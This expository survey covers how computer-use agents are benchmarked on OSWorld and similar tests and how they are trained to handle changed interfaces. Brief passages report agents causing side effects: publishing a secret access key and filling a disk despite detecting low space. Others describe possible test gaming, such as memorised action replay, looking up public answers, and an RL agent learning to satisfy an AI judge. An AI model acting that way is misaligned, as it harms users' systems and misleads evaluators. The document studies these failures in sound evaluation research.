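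OSWorld runs ordinary desktop programs, such as LibreOffice and Chrome, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the experimenter can restore to an earlier state. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), each task has an instruction, a snapshot of the machine with its open files and windows, and a script that inspects the machine when the agent has finished.

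Live websites are the most realistic test environments and the hardest to keep stable, as Zhang and colleagues found when their repaired scripts broke again. Model fees can be high in any environment that lets an agent run freely. In *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, the vendor Browser Use reports a test on live websites with its own software. Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the 100 tasks for $580.87, or about $5.81 per task. Long desktop tasks cost more. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for one run of all 108 tasks.

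### What the environments leave out

Logins are awkward to test because real services try to block automated programs. Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and the benchmark's official page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, lets testers omit them because a change of network address can break the setup. The choice slightly affects the score. An agent that completes 310 of the other 361 tasks scores 85.9%, but it would score 84.0% if it also attempted the eight Google Drive tasks and failed them all.

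Most environments also include only one user, so nobody else edits the document or sends a message while the agent works. *OSWorld 2.0* is a partial exception. In 10 of its 108 tasks, an email or chat message arrives during the attempt, and in 6 the screen moves between the agent's screenshot and its click.

*OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 custom-built websites, including an inbox, a bank and a team chat, partly to avoid the changing layouts and anti-bot measures of real sites. This keeps the tasks the same for agents tested a month apart, but it also means that an agent can get a high score without ever encountering a redesigned page.

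Resetting a virtual machine undoes actions that would otherwise be irreversible, and a verifier that checks only for the requested result does not detect the damage they cause. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore includes separate checks for side effects in some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a software project but published a secret access key with it. Another detected that the disk had about 398 MB left, but still downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. On live websites the damage would be real, so testers tend to avoid tasks that involve spending money or contacting people, which are among the tasks where mistakes matter most.

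### What a pass on OSWorld means

The research group Epoch AI examined every task in a version of OSWorld from after July 2025, when the best models scored almost 70%. One analyst classified the tasks and a second checked a random sample. The median task needs six actions, and only about 12% need more than 20. A typical request is to fill the background layer of an image with green while leaving the object unchanged.

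Many tasks require little use of the graphical interface. An agent can complete about 15% of tasks with a terminal alone, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. One of these tasks is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file with code, and the verifier accepts the result.

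When the best agents completed less than half of the tasks, most of their successes could in principle have come from this 45%. That is no longer possible. Suppose an agent completes all of those tasks and 86.0% of the whole test, the score that Claude Fable 5 reached in August 2026. It must then have completed at least

$$\frac{86.0 - 45}{55} \approx 75\%$$

of the tasks that do require substantial graphical work, provided that the version it took has the same mix. Code can raise a leading agent's score, but it can't account for most of it.

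About 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the internet. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend, and its verifier looks for particular elements at exact positions in the structure of TripAdvisor's page. If TripAdvisor reorganises its code, every agent will fail the task, even if the page looks the same and the agent finds the right hotel. The verifier has the same weakness as the old record-and-replay scripts, and its errors lower the agents' scores.

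OSWorld itself has also changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a revision that, by Epoch AI's account, altered most instructions and verifiers. The developers then changed about another 10% of the instructions. Correcting impossible tasks is sensible, but it raises later scores even if the agents have not improved, and scores from 2024 and 2026 do not cover the same set of tasks.

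Epoch AI also found many ambiguous instructions. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide, and the two analysts disagreed about whether this meant the text or the box. Such tasks partly test whether an agent can guess what the author meant. A small difference between two OSWorld scores shows a difference in graphical skill only if code, wording and revisions can be ruled out as causes.

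### Wrong verdicts

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, which can raise or lower scores. One rental-car task calls for pickup on the 10th and return on the 11th, but its verifier also requires an unstated time of noon on both days. In another task, a user who can't click on the right cell in a spreadsheet asks the agent to zoom out a little. The verifier accepts any reduction in zoom, even one that makes the cells unreadable.

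In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues checked 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures to see whether the agent had really failed (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
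|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The type of environment affects which errors a benchmark has. AssistantBench uses the open web, and its broken tasks came from dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. WebArena's sites don't change, but its verifiers compare answers too rigidly. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a books forum and was still marked wrong. OSWorld's verifiers missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks requires a battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena's verifiers check specific records in a business application, and the audit found no errors in them.

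The 15.3% is a rough figure. With 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the individual benchmarks have far fewer attempts. The share considered wrongly scored also varied by reviewer. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewed, it ranged from 7.7% for the Claude model to 20.2% for one of the human groups, though this set contained the hardest cases.

An auditor who looks only at failures will find only errors that made agents look worse. If $s$ is the published success rate, $w$ the share of failures that should have been successes and $f$ the share of successes that should have been failures, the corrected rate is

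$$s(1-f) + w(1-s).$$

For an agent with a published success rate of 86%, applying the audit's 17.5% error rate for OSWorld to its recorded failures would add about 2.5 points. But if 3% of its recorded successes were also wrong, correcting those would subtract about 2.6 points and leave the score almost unchanged. Dong and colleagues did not audit successes, so their results don't show whether benchmarks underrate agents overall.

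Benchmark errors matter more as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and every agent fails them, those tasks account for 7% of the failures of an agent that completes 30% of the benchmark, but half of the failures of one that completes 90%. Rankings of the strongest agents on such a test may reflect how well they satisfy faulty verifiers.

Dong and colleagues attributed 13.9% of the 122 real failures to clicking the wrong place or carrying out an action badly. In 29.5%, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Most of the agents were older, however, and the reviewers agreed much less about causes than about verdicts.

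### High scores that did not carry over

An agent can also earn its score legitimately on one set of tasks and do far worse on another. Xue, Qi and colleagues gave an early example in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Several agents' advertised success rates were near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live-web test. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the new tasks, and most of the others completed only about 30%, no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The WebVoyager tasks had been too easy, since an agent that did little more than use Google Search could complete 51% of them.

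Those agents are now obsolete, and the result doesn't show what current ones can do, but the pattern recurred in 2026 among small open models. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test with a wider range of desktop software, GUI-OWL-1.5-8B completed 5.7% of the tasks, compared with a reported 52.3% on OSWorld. EvoCUA-8B completed 10.9%, compared with 46.1%. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3%, so a strong general model could do most of the tasks. *OpenComputer* attributes the gap to poor generalisation. Harder tasks must explain part of it, but models that complete about half the tasks in one desktop test and few in another have probably learned a lot that applies only to the first.

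### How a fixed task can reward memory

Consider an OSWorld task in which a presentation is open and the user asks for copies of the last two slides. Every attempt starts from the same snapshot, so the same slides are in the same places. If the programs respond in the same way each time, the next state depends only on the current state and the action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

In a deterministic environment, an agent that starts in the same state and repeats a successful list of actions will reach the same final state. The verifier checks only that final state, so it passes an agent that repeats the list without using the screenshots. The same list would fail on a presentation with one more slide, or with the window in another place.

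Replaying a list of actions in this way does work in practice, and *Lost in Recovery* relies on it to check restored states. A model could learn such a list if its training included the test tasks or close copies of them. It could also learn something more general, such as which menu a request needs, which would still help if a window moved but not if the menu were redesigned. An agent with internet access could look up the answer during the test, since OSWorld's files are public. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but knew of no case of it happening.

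An experimenter can detect memorised actions by keeping the request and changing the details. Dong and colleagues recommend generating tasks with new file names, layouts and data values, so that a memorised answer no longer fits. The closest evidence for a strong model comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on altered desktops and found that it lost only a few points. An agent that replayed fixed coordinates would have failed many of the tasks that involve the dock, so Claude's score can't come mainly from memorised clicks. The test could not detect memorised sequences of steps, because the menus and the data stayed the same.

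### Two scores with one name

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* reported a best result of 20.6%. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra under the same benchmark name, but the two numbers measure different things.

A typical task in *OSWorld 2.0* is to file a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's instructions, find receipts in an inbox and charges in a bank account, and take the employee's details from an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to ask the user, played by another model, about an inconsistency. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld.

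Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as a correct amount or an attached receipt. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent satisfies checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 within each task. For $N$ tasks, the two scores are

$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_{ij}c_{ij}, \qquad \text{full completion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} c_{ij}.$$

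The product is 1 only if every checkpoint passes. An agent that misses one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task has a partial score of 96.3% and a full-completion rate of zero. Which score is more useful depends on the user. Someone who will review the expense claim anyway may find 26 correct entries useful, but someone who lets the agent submit it needs all 27 to be correct.

The 20.6% is the share of all 108 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed, while OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score. It is better compared with Opus 4.8's partial score from June, 54.8%. Those two scores are still only loosely comparable, because OpenAI used a revised release from August and only the tasks that work without internet access. On that subset, OpenAI's announcement lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra led Opus 5 by 2.4 points.

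The announcement does not include a full-completion rate for GPT-6 Astra. Other agents with partial scores between 69% and 74% fully completed between 28% and 39% of the tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's rate is likely similar. But an agent that tends to miss one detail in every task would have a lower full-completion rate than its partial score suggests.

### Current scores

The best agents score close to the maximum on OSWorld-Verified. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the first OSWorld paper reported scores of 12.24% for the best model in 2024 and 72.36% for people. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. By November, an improved harness had raised the best score to 93.5%.

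If 10% of the tasks were still impossible to pass, no agent could score above 90%. The developers must have repaired some of the faulty tasks since Epoch AI's review, or the errors must be ones that still let agents pass, such as lax verifiers. The comparison with people is also imprecise, because the human score comes from college students who attempted the tasks before they were revised.

The table shows published OSWorld 2.0 results in percent. It combines the benchmark's official leaderboard, which the data company Snorkel AI hosts, with the vendor Steel's tracker, which lists the conditions behind each score.

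| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | Leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | Leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0 | 66.9 | Meta's own run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4 | 68.3 | Leaderboard, a run by Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3 | 73.0 | Simular's own run |
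| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | Leaderboard, a run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | Benchmark's developers, June release |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6 | OpenAI, offline subset |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2 | Google, offline subset |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice because the leaderboard has two entries for it. Both use the same effort setting and tools, but their full-completion scores differ by 13 points, and the leaderboard does not explain why. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 5, 39.6%, lies between the two. It comes from a copy of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 launch table that Tabbit published, and was apparently measured under the same modified conditions as the 41.7% for Fable 5.1.

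The top entry also can't be a single run of all 108 tasks, since 47 completed tasks would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. It may leave some tasks out. Chance adds a margin of error of about 9 points either way for a rate near 44% on 108 tasks. The order of the leading agents is therefore uncertain, but the share of tasks fully completed has clearly risen since June, from about a fifth to between a third and just under a half.

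Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, appears on the leaderboard or in Steel's tracker. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI puts the gap at 5.5 points instead of 0.6 and notes that the result for Fable 5.2 omits nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Counting those tasks as failures would widen the 0.6-point gap, which may explain part of the disagreement.

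Revisions to a test also make its scores hard to compare. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Its successor is better but now has a lower score, presumably because version 1.1 of the test is harder or graded more strictly. The test is also a weak measure of graphical skill, because only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, and agents can use commands and code for the rest.

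### Is computer use solved?

The case that computer use is largely solved rests on short tasks. Agents now outscore the people in the original study on OSWorld-Verified, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report such scores. The best models also find small controls on crowded screens far more reliably than they did a year ago. Earlier agents took longer than people on OSWorld's tasks, which used to be an argument against this view. But in OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0's offline subset, less than half the median time for a skilled person on the full set.

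Those who think computer use is far from solved cite agents' results on complete jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that high scores on the older OSWorld test overstate progress because its tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications. In its experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 5 has since roughly doubled the overall completion rate, so these figures no longer describe the best agents. But even in the most favourable result, more than half of the tasks were left incomplete.

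Both sides can be right because the two tests depend on different skills. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents forgetting a condition in the request, missing a message that arrived during the work, guessing when they should have asked, or not checking the result, rather than to problems with clicking. Agents spent less than 7% of their activity noticing and repairing mistakes. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, direct commands and files, so a low score on this test is weak evidence of how well it handles a graphical interface. For example, an agent may operate a calendar as well as a person does and still book a dentist appointment for a day when the surgery is closed, because it never opened the email about the closure.

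Neither score shows much about how agents handle interface changes. OSWorld restores the same desktop for every attempt, and the websites in *OSWorld 2.0* keep their design. The closest test is the group of 10 tasks in which new information arrives partway through. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% and 46% on these, compared with about 49% over all tasks. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to the tasks themselves. A late email also changes what the agent should do without changing the layout of the interface.

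## Training agents for interfaces they have not seen

Like the tests, most training uses only one version of each program. Developers cannot record demonstrations on a version that doesn't exist yet, so what the agent learns from existing versions has to carry over to new ones. Ishmam and Marino used TimeWarp, which has six versions of each site, to test whether this works. They trained an agent on some designs and tested it on another.

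### One plan for six versions

Recording demonstrations by hand on six versions means doing the same work six times. In TimeTraj, the collection method that Ishmam and Marino propose, a person works on one version only:

1. Language models draft a plan for the task from the goal and the expected answer.
2. A person tries the task on one version of the site, corrects the plan and adds checkpoints, such as a fact to confirm. The plan must not depend on the layout of that version.
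3. GPT-5, the teacher, carries out the plan on every version. At each step it writes its reasoning, a plan, notes to remember and an action.
4. A judge compares the final answer with the expected one and discards failed attempts.
5. A smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce everything the teacher wrote.

In a trial with 20 goals, people took 27 seconds per goal to correct a plan and 1 minute 57 seconds to record a demonstration. When a site changes, the teacher can rerun the old plans on the new version.

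Ordinary behaviour cloning teaches the student only the action $a$. Here, the student learns the full response $y$, which also contains the reasoning $c$, the plan $p$ and the notes $m$. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\bigr], \qquad y = (c, p, m, a),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of accepted recordings and $h$ is the history at that step. The loss falls as the student gives the teacher's response a higher probability. The history contains the current page and the agent's earlier responses, but not the earlier pages. If the agent reads on one page that Thursday at 3 p.m. is free, it has to write that down to use it two pages later. A student that learns only actions never learns to take such notes.

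The table gives success rates in percent over all six versions. All the trained models worked from the accessibility tree.

| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 28.8 | 0.7 |
| Actions only, sixth version | 19.5 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Actions only, all versions | 18.5 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| Actions and reasoning, all versions | 27.4 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Full response, all versions | 37.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |

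Learning the full response nearly doubled Qwen-3 4B's success rate, while learning only the actions lowered it slightly. For two of the three models, learning only the actions from six versions was no better than learning them from one. The plan seems to be the most useful addition to the actions. In a separate comparison on the sixth version, adding only the plan raised the success rate from 23.3% to 29.5%, more than adding only the reasoning or only the notes. Adding all three raised it to 38.5%.

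The Qwen variant that already reasons at length gained nothing from any of this training. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's way of reasoning may not match the student's.

Training improved Qwen-3 4B's performance on every version but did not make it more even across them. The gap between its best and worst versions grew from 4.5 to 5.8 points. The flip rate, the share of goals solved on some versions and failed on others, fell from 75% to 64%. Even a 64% flip rate is evidence of some consistency, because an agent with a 37.7% success rate would have a flip rate of about 94% if luck alone decided each attempt.

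### Testing on a version left out of training

Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B on the full responses from some versions and tested it on all six to find out whether the training carries over to a new design. None of these models had been trained on the sixth version, the minimal design.

| Trained on | First (oldest) | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
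| First version | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Fifth version | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| First to fifth | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Compared with no training, training on the oldest version raised the agent's success rate by one point on that version but lowered it by nine points on the fifth. The success rate also fell steadily as the design became less like the one used in training. A developer who tested this agent only on the version it was trained on would see the small gain but not the loss on the fifth.

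The model trained on five versions completed 29.7% of the tasks on the unseen sixth, only 1.5 points below its average on the five used in training. When Ishmam and Marino added the sixth version to the training data, the completion rate on that version rose to 38.5%. But the average on the other five also rose, from 31.2% to 37.5%, so most of the gain on the sixth did not come from training on its design.

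This is the best controlled evidence that practice on several versions helps with a new one. However, training on five versions also provides about five times as many recordings, roughly 630 instead of 126, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The sixth version may also be an easy test, since the untrained model already did best on it. Holding out the fifth version for testing would be harder because it has pop-ups and hidden search boxes.

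Of the other two models, Llama-3.1 8B rose on the unseen version from 0.8% without training to 26.2% after training on five versions, while Qwen-3 4B Thinking fell slightly, from 29.5% to 27.9%. There is no comparable result for agents that use screenshots.

### Reinforcement learning in working software

Reinforcement learning needs only a verifier and working software, usually in many copies that run at once, whereas imitation needs a teacher that can already do the task. *DigiRL* (2024) was an early demonstration of this approach on phones. It ran Android emulators in parallel, used a vision-language model as the evaluator, and trained its agent first on stored attempts and then on new ones. The agent completed 68.2% of its tasks from Android in the Wild, compared with 17.7% for earlier agents.

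ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger system, with several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. For general web practice, models identified the main functions of 690 websites and wrote tasks for them. A verifier can't access public websites' stored data, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged attempts at these tasks from the written history and the last five screenshots.

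That judge accepted many failures as successes when tested on 300 attempts that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and wrongly accepted failures, was 83.8 out of 100. Training still improved the agent. ByteDance's explanation is that a failed attempt can contain many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does some good as well as some harm.

*VeriCUA* (2026) tries to improve the judge. A model that sees only the agent's screenshots cannot verify anything they don't show, so VeriCUA's judge operates the software after the agent has finished, for example by opening other slides in a presentation. Agents trained with its rewards gained 3.21 points in pass@4 overall and 5.40 points on tasks across several applications that were absent from training. The judge was trained only in OSWorld, but its verdicts also matched the true outcomes best in unfamiliar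 phone and web environments.

A second difficulty is that successes may be rare. Many systems compare several attempts at the same task, as the AgentHijack remedy does, and learn nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that eight attempts at a task include both a success and a failure is 99% if the agent completes the task half the time, 34% if it completes it 5% of the time, and 8% if it completes it 1% of the time. The agent therefore gets the least information per attempt from the software it most needs to practice on. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) rewards intermediate steps as well as the final result, which allowed its agent to learn from 4.4 times as many tasks.

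Every attempt also needs a fresh starting state. In *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of copied websites, a reset takes 6.68 seconds on average. Eight attempts at each of its 2,288 training tasks would require 34 hours of resets if they ran one after another. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but some attempts take longer than others, so UI-TARS-2 starts each training update when enough attempts have finished and leaves the slow ones running for a later update.

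Most of UI-TARS-2's reinforcement learning on graphical tasks took place in browsers. This training raised the agent's success rate from 83.7% to 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. The last two gains correspond to about 17 and 10 tasks. ByteDance presents them as transfer to environments the agent had not seen, but says only that these domains were not the "primary focus" of training. Earlier training stages used desktop and phone recordings, so the agent may already have known some of the software. The results are therefore good evidence that browser training can improve performance outside the browser, but weaker evidence that it helps with unfamiliar interfaces.

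### Practice apps written by code models

Live websites are awkward for training agents for the same reasons they are awkward for testing them. Ullrich and colleagues report that a full copy of a site can take more than 100 GB. Their OpenApps needs less than 10 MB of memory but has only six apps. Code-writing models have made it possible to produce thousands of small practice apps.

For *Weblica* (2026), Claude Code wrote 2,560 training websites with 44,227 tasks. The sites have no server, store data such as shopping basket contents in the browser, and reset in 50 to 150 milliseconds. *MintAct* (2026) also uses a coding agent, and provides about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 phone and desktop environments. The coding agent starts from a skill that the computer-use agent should learn, writes an app and tasks that require that skill, and revises them until the tasks are solvable. The environments run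 without an emulator or a virtual machine.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from *InfiniteWeb*, which trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks in generated websites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 24.5 | 31.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0 | 28.7 |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | 6.4 | 10.3 |

The agent improved most on the desktop, although it practiced only on websites. It may have learned habits that are useful everywhere, such as checking the page before declaring a task done. Those habits would also help after a redesign, but none of these tests changes an interface while keeping the task the same. The starting model was also weak, and stronger agents may already have these habits.

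### Copies of commercial websites

A generated shop may be simpler and more regular than any real shop, so *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives a coding agent screenshots of a real site and has it build a working copy, with scripts that start and reset it. *WebHarbor* adds human review. Over about five months, 57 contributors and their coding agents copied 153 websites, including the parts behind a login. Review was necessary because in a pilot of 26 copies, 13 had visual faults, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions.

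The WebHarbor team compared practice on live websites with practice on the copies. Both agents started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned from demonstrations. One agent, OpenWebRL, then practised on 704 live websites, and the other practised on copies of 123 sites, with the same training method and type of reward. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | After demonstrations | Then live websites | Then copies |
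|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, agent has to log in | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| WebHarbor's own test | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The 21-point gain on WebVoyager is the strongest sign of transfer to real websites, because the team left all 15 WebVoyager sites out of training. Online-Mind2Web is a weaker test of transfer, because the agent had practised on copies of most of the benchmark's sites, though not on its tasks. The size of the agent's lead over OpenWebRL on the live tests is uncertain. OpenWebRL's figures come from its own earlier report, and both sets of results exclude invalid attempts. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in the team's experiments, so the two agents were probably not scored on the same tasks.

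On the other three tests, the agent trained on live websites scored lower than it had before training. It practiced on almost six times as many sites, but tasks on public websites are mostly searches for information, while WebArena and WebHarbor include many tasks that change an account or place an order. Practice on many sites evidently did not make up for the missing kinds of task, and it may have weakened skills the model already had.

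Practice on the copies helped little on WebHarbor's own test. The success rate rose by only 0.9 points when programs checked the site's data, but by 6 points (from 35.5% to 41.5%) when an AI judge decided success. During training, GPT-4.1 set the reward by scoring the final answer, so the agent may have become better at producing answers that satisfy a judge than at leaving the site in the right state.

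GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of the same test according to the programs, so these copies are easy for the best agents and are mainly useful for training smaller ones.

### Models that predict the next screen

A learned world model dispenses with the app altogether. It estimates

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next screen, given the current screen and the action. With a good predictor, an agent could practise in software that nobody had installed or copied.

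*AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses an image generator to create synthetic trajectories for training agents on interfaces they have not seen. The system plans how the interface should change, draws the next screenshot, finds the position of the click and removes transitions with visible faults. Testing in real software is still essential, because a generated calendar can show an appointment as saved when the real one would have rejected the date.

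Errors also accumulate over predicted screens, as they do over an agent's own steps. At 95% accuracy per screen, only about 36% of 20-step trajectories would be entirely correct. Predicting a few screens from a real one is therefore safer than imagining a long task.

Other systems learn how software responds without generating images of the screen. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) predicts the result of an action as a list of numbers, which it uses to judge which action is best. It reports consistent gains over both the original agents and models that generate screen images, and the method runs much faster than those models. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) has an agent explore software on its own, then trains a model on how the interface responded before the model learns any tasks.

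A predictor learns from existing software, so it can generate a new look for the calendar but cannot reliably predict how a redesigned booking process will behave. It may also help little when the agent has better information. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* reaches that conclusion for agents that have a tutorial, but a redesign could make both the tutorial and the predictor out of date.

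Evidence of transfer to real software is stronger for generated apps and copied websites than for predicted screens. An app with working code at least enforces its own rules, so an agent that succeeds there has completed a real sequence of steps.

### Updating an agent without losing old skills

Developers can also wait for the new version and retrain the agent. Training only on the latest version takes the least compute, but it can damage earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B on TimeWarp's sixth version and then on its first. Both models did worse on the sixth version afterwards.

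Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CGL*, measured forgetting over a longer sequence. They divided recordings from 89 Android apps into seven categories, such as shopping and travel, and trained a model on one category after another without access to the earlier data. Let $A_{n,k}$ be the accuracy on category $k$ after training on category $n$. With $N$ categories, the average change is

$$F = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\bigl(A_{N,k} - A_{k,k}\bigr).$$

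If the model gets 80% of shopping steps right just after learning that category and 74% at the end, shopping contributes −6 points. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with accuracy measured per step on recorded screens.

| Training method | Final accuracy (%) | Change on earlier categories (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.9 | −5.73 |
| Imitation with 5% of the old data | 79.8 | −3.11 |
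| Imitation with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour | 80.8 | −1.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.5 | −0.62 |
| CGL | 82.3 | −0.02 |
| Imitation on all categories at once | 83.5 | – |

Yao and colleagues found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with imitation, but a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour and the size of the updates may account for most of the difference. Their reinforcement learning included this penalty, and adding it to imitation removed more than 80% of the forgetting, although reinforcement learning still did slightly better. Plain imitation also used a learning rate ten times as high, which makes larger changes to the model at each update. The results therefore give only limited support to their conclusion that reinforcement learning is naturally more resistant to forgetting.

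CGL, their own method, combines the two. The model makes eight attempts at a step, and if none earns the full reward, it learns from the recorded demonstration instead. This also deals with the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. When the update from imitation, $g_I$, conflicts with the update from reinforcement learning, $g_R$, the program removes the conflicting part:

$$g_I' = g_I - \frac{g_I \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R \qquad \text{if } g_I \cdot g_R < 0.$$

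For example, if $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_I = (-3, 4)$, the corrected update is $(0, 4)$. This update keeps the part of the demonstration that does not undo what the model has just learned through reinforcement learning. In the experiments, this almost eliminated forgetting, though training on all the categories at once still gave the highest accuracy.

A sequence of redesigns differs from a sequence of app categories because each redesign replaces an earlier layout. After a developer redesigns a calendar app, forgetting the old layout does no harm, and may help if the agent would otherwise click where a button used to be. *GUI-AC* (2026) identifies this as one cause of poor grounding after an update, since the model still assigns high confidence to actions it learned on earlier interfaces. But a new version often reaches some users months before others, and the agent still has to operate all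 its other programs, so it needs to give up one layout without losing the rest.

In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied agents when the type of software or the screen resolution changes over time. They found that existing training methods did not keep grounding stable, which they attributed partly to rewards that make a model adapt too closely to fixed coordinates and control sizes. They added rewards meant to keep the model aligned with targets whose position and size change.

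UI-TARS-2 avoids a sequence altogether. ByteDance trained separate copies of one model for different kinds of work and then took a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1.$$

On tasks that combine several kinds of work, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each. In principle, a developer could train a copy on the new calendar and merge it in the same way. But two versions of one program may require opposite actions on similar screens, and averaging might then make the model worse at using both.

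### Does variety make agents robust?

Ishmam and Marino offer a mathematical argument for training on many versions. Suppose a developer trains on $k$ versions drawn at random from all the versions an agent might meet, with $M$ examples from each. With high probability,

$$\text{loss on a new version} \le \text{training loss} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{kM}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{k}},$$

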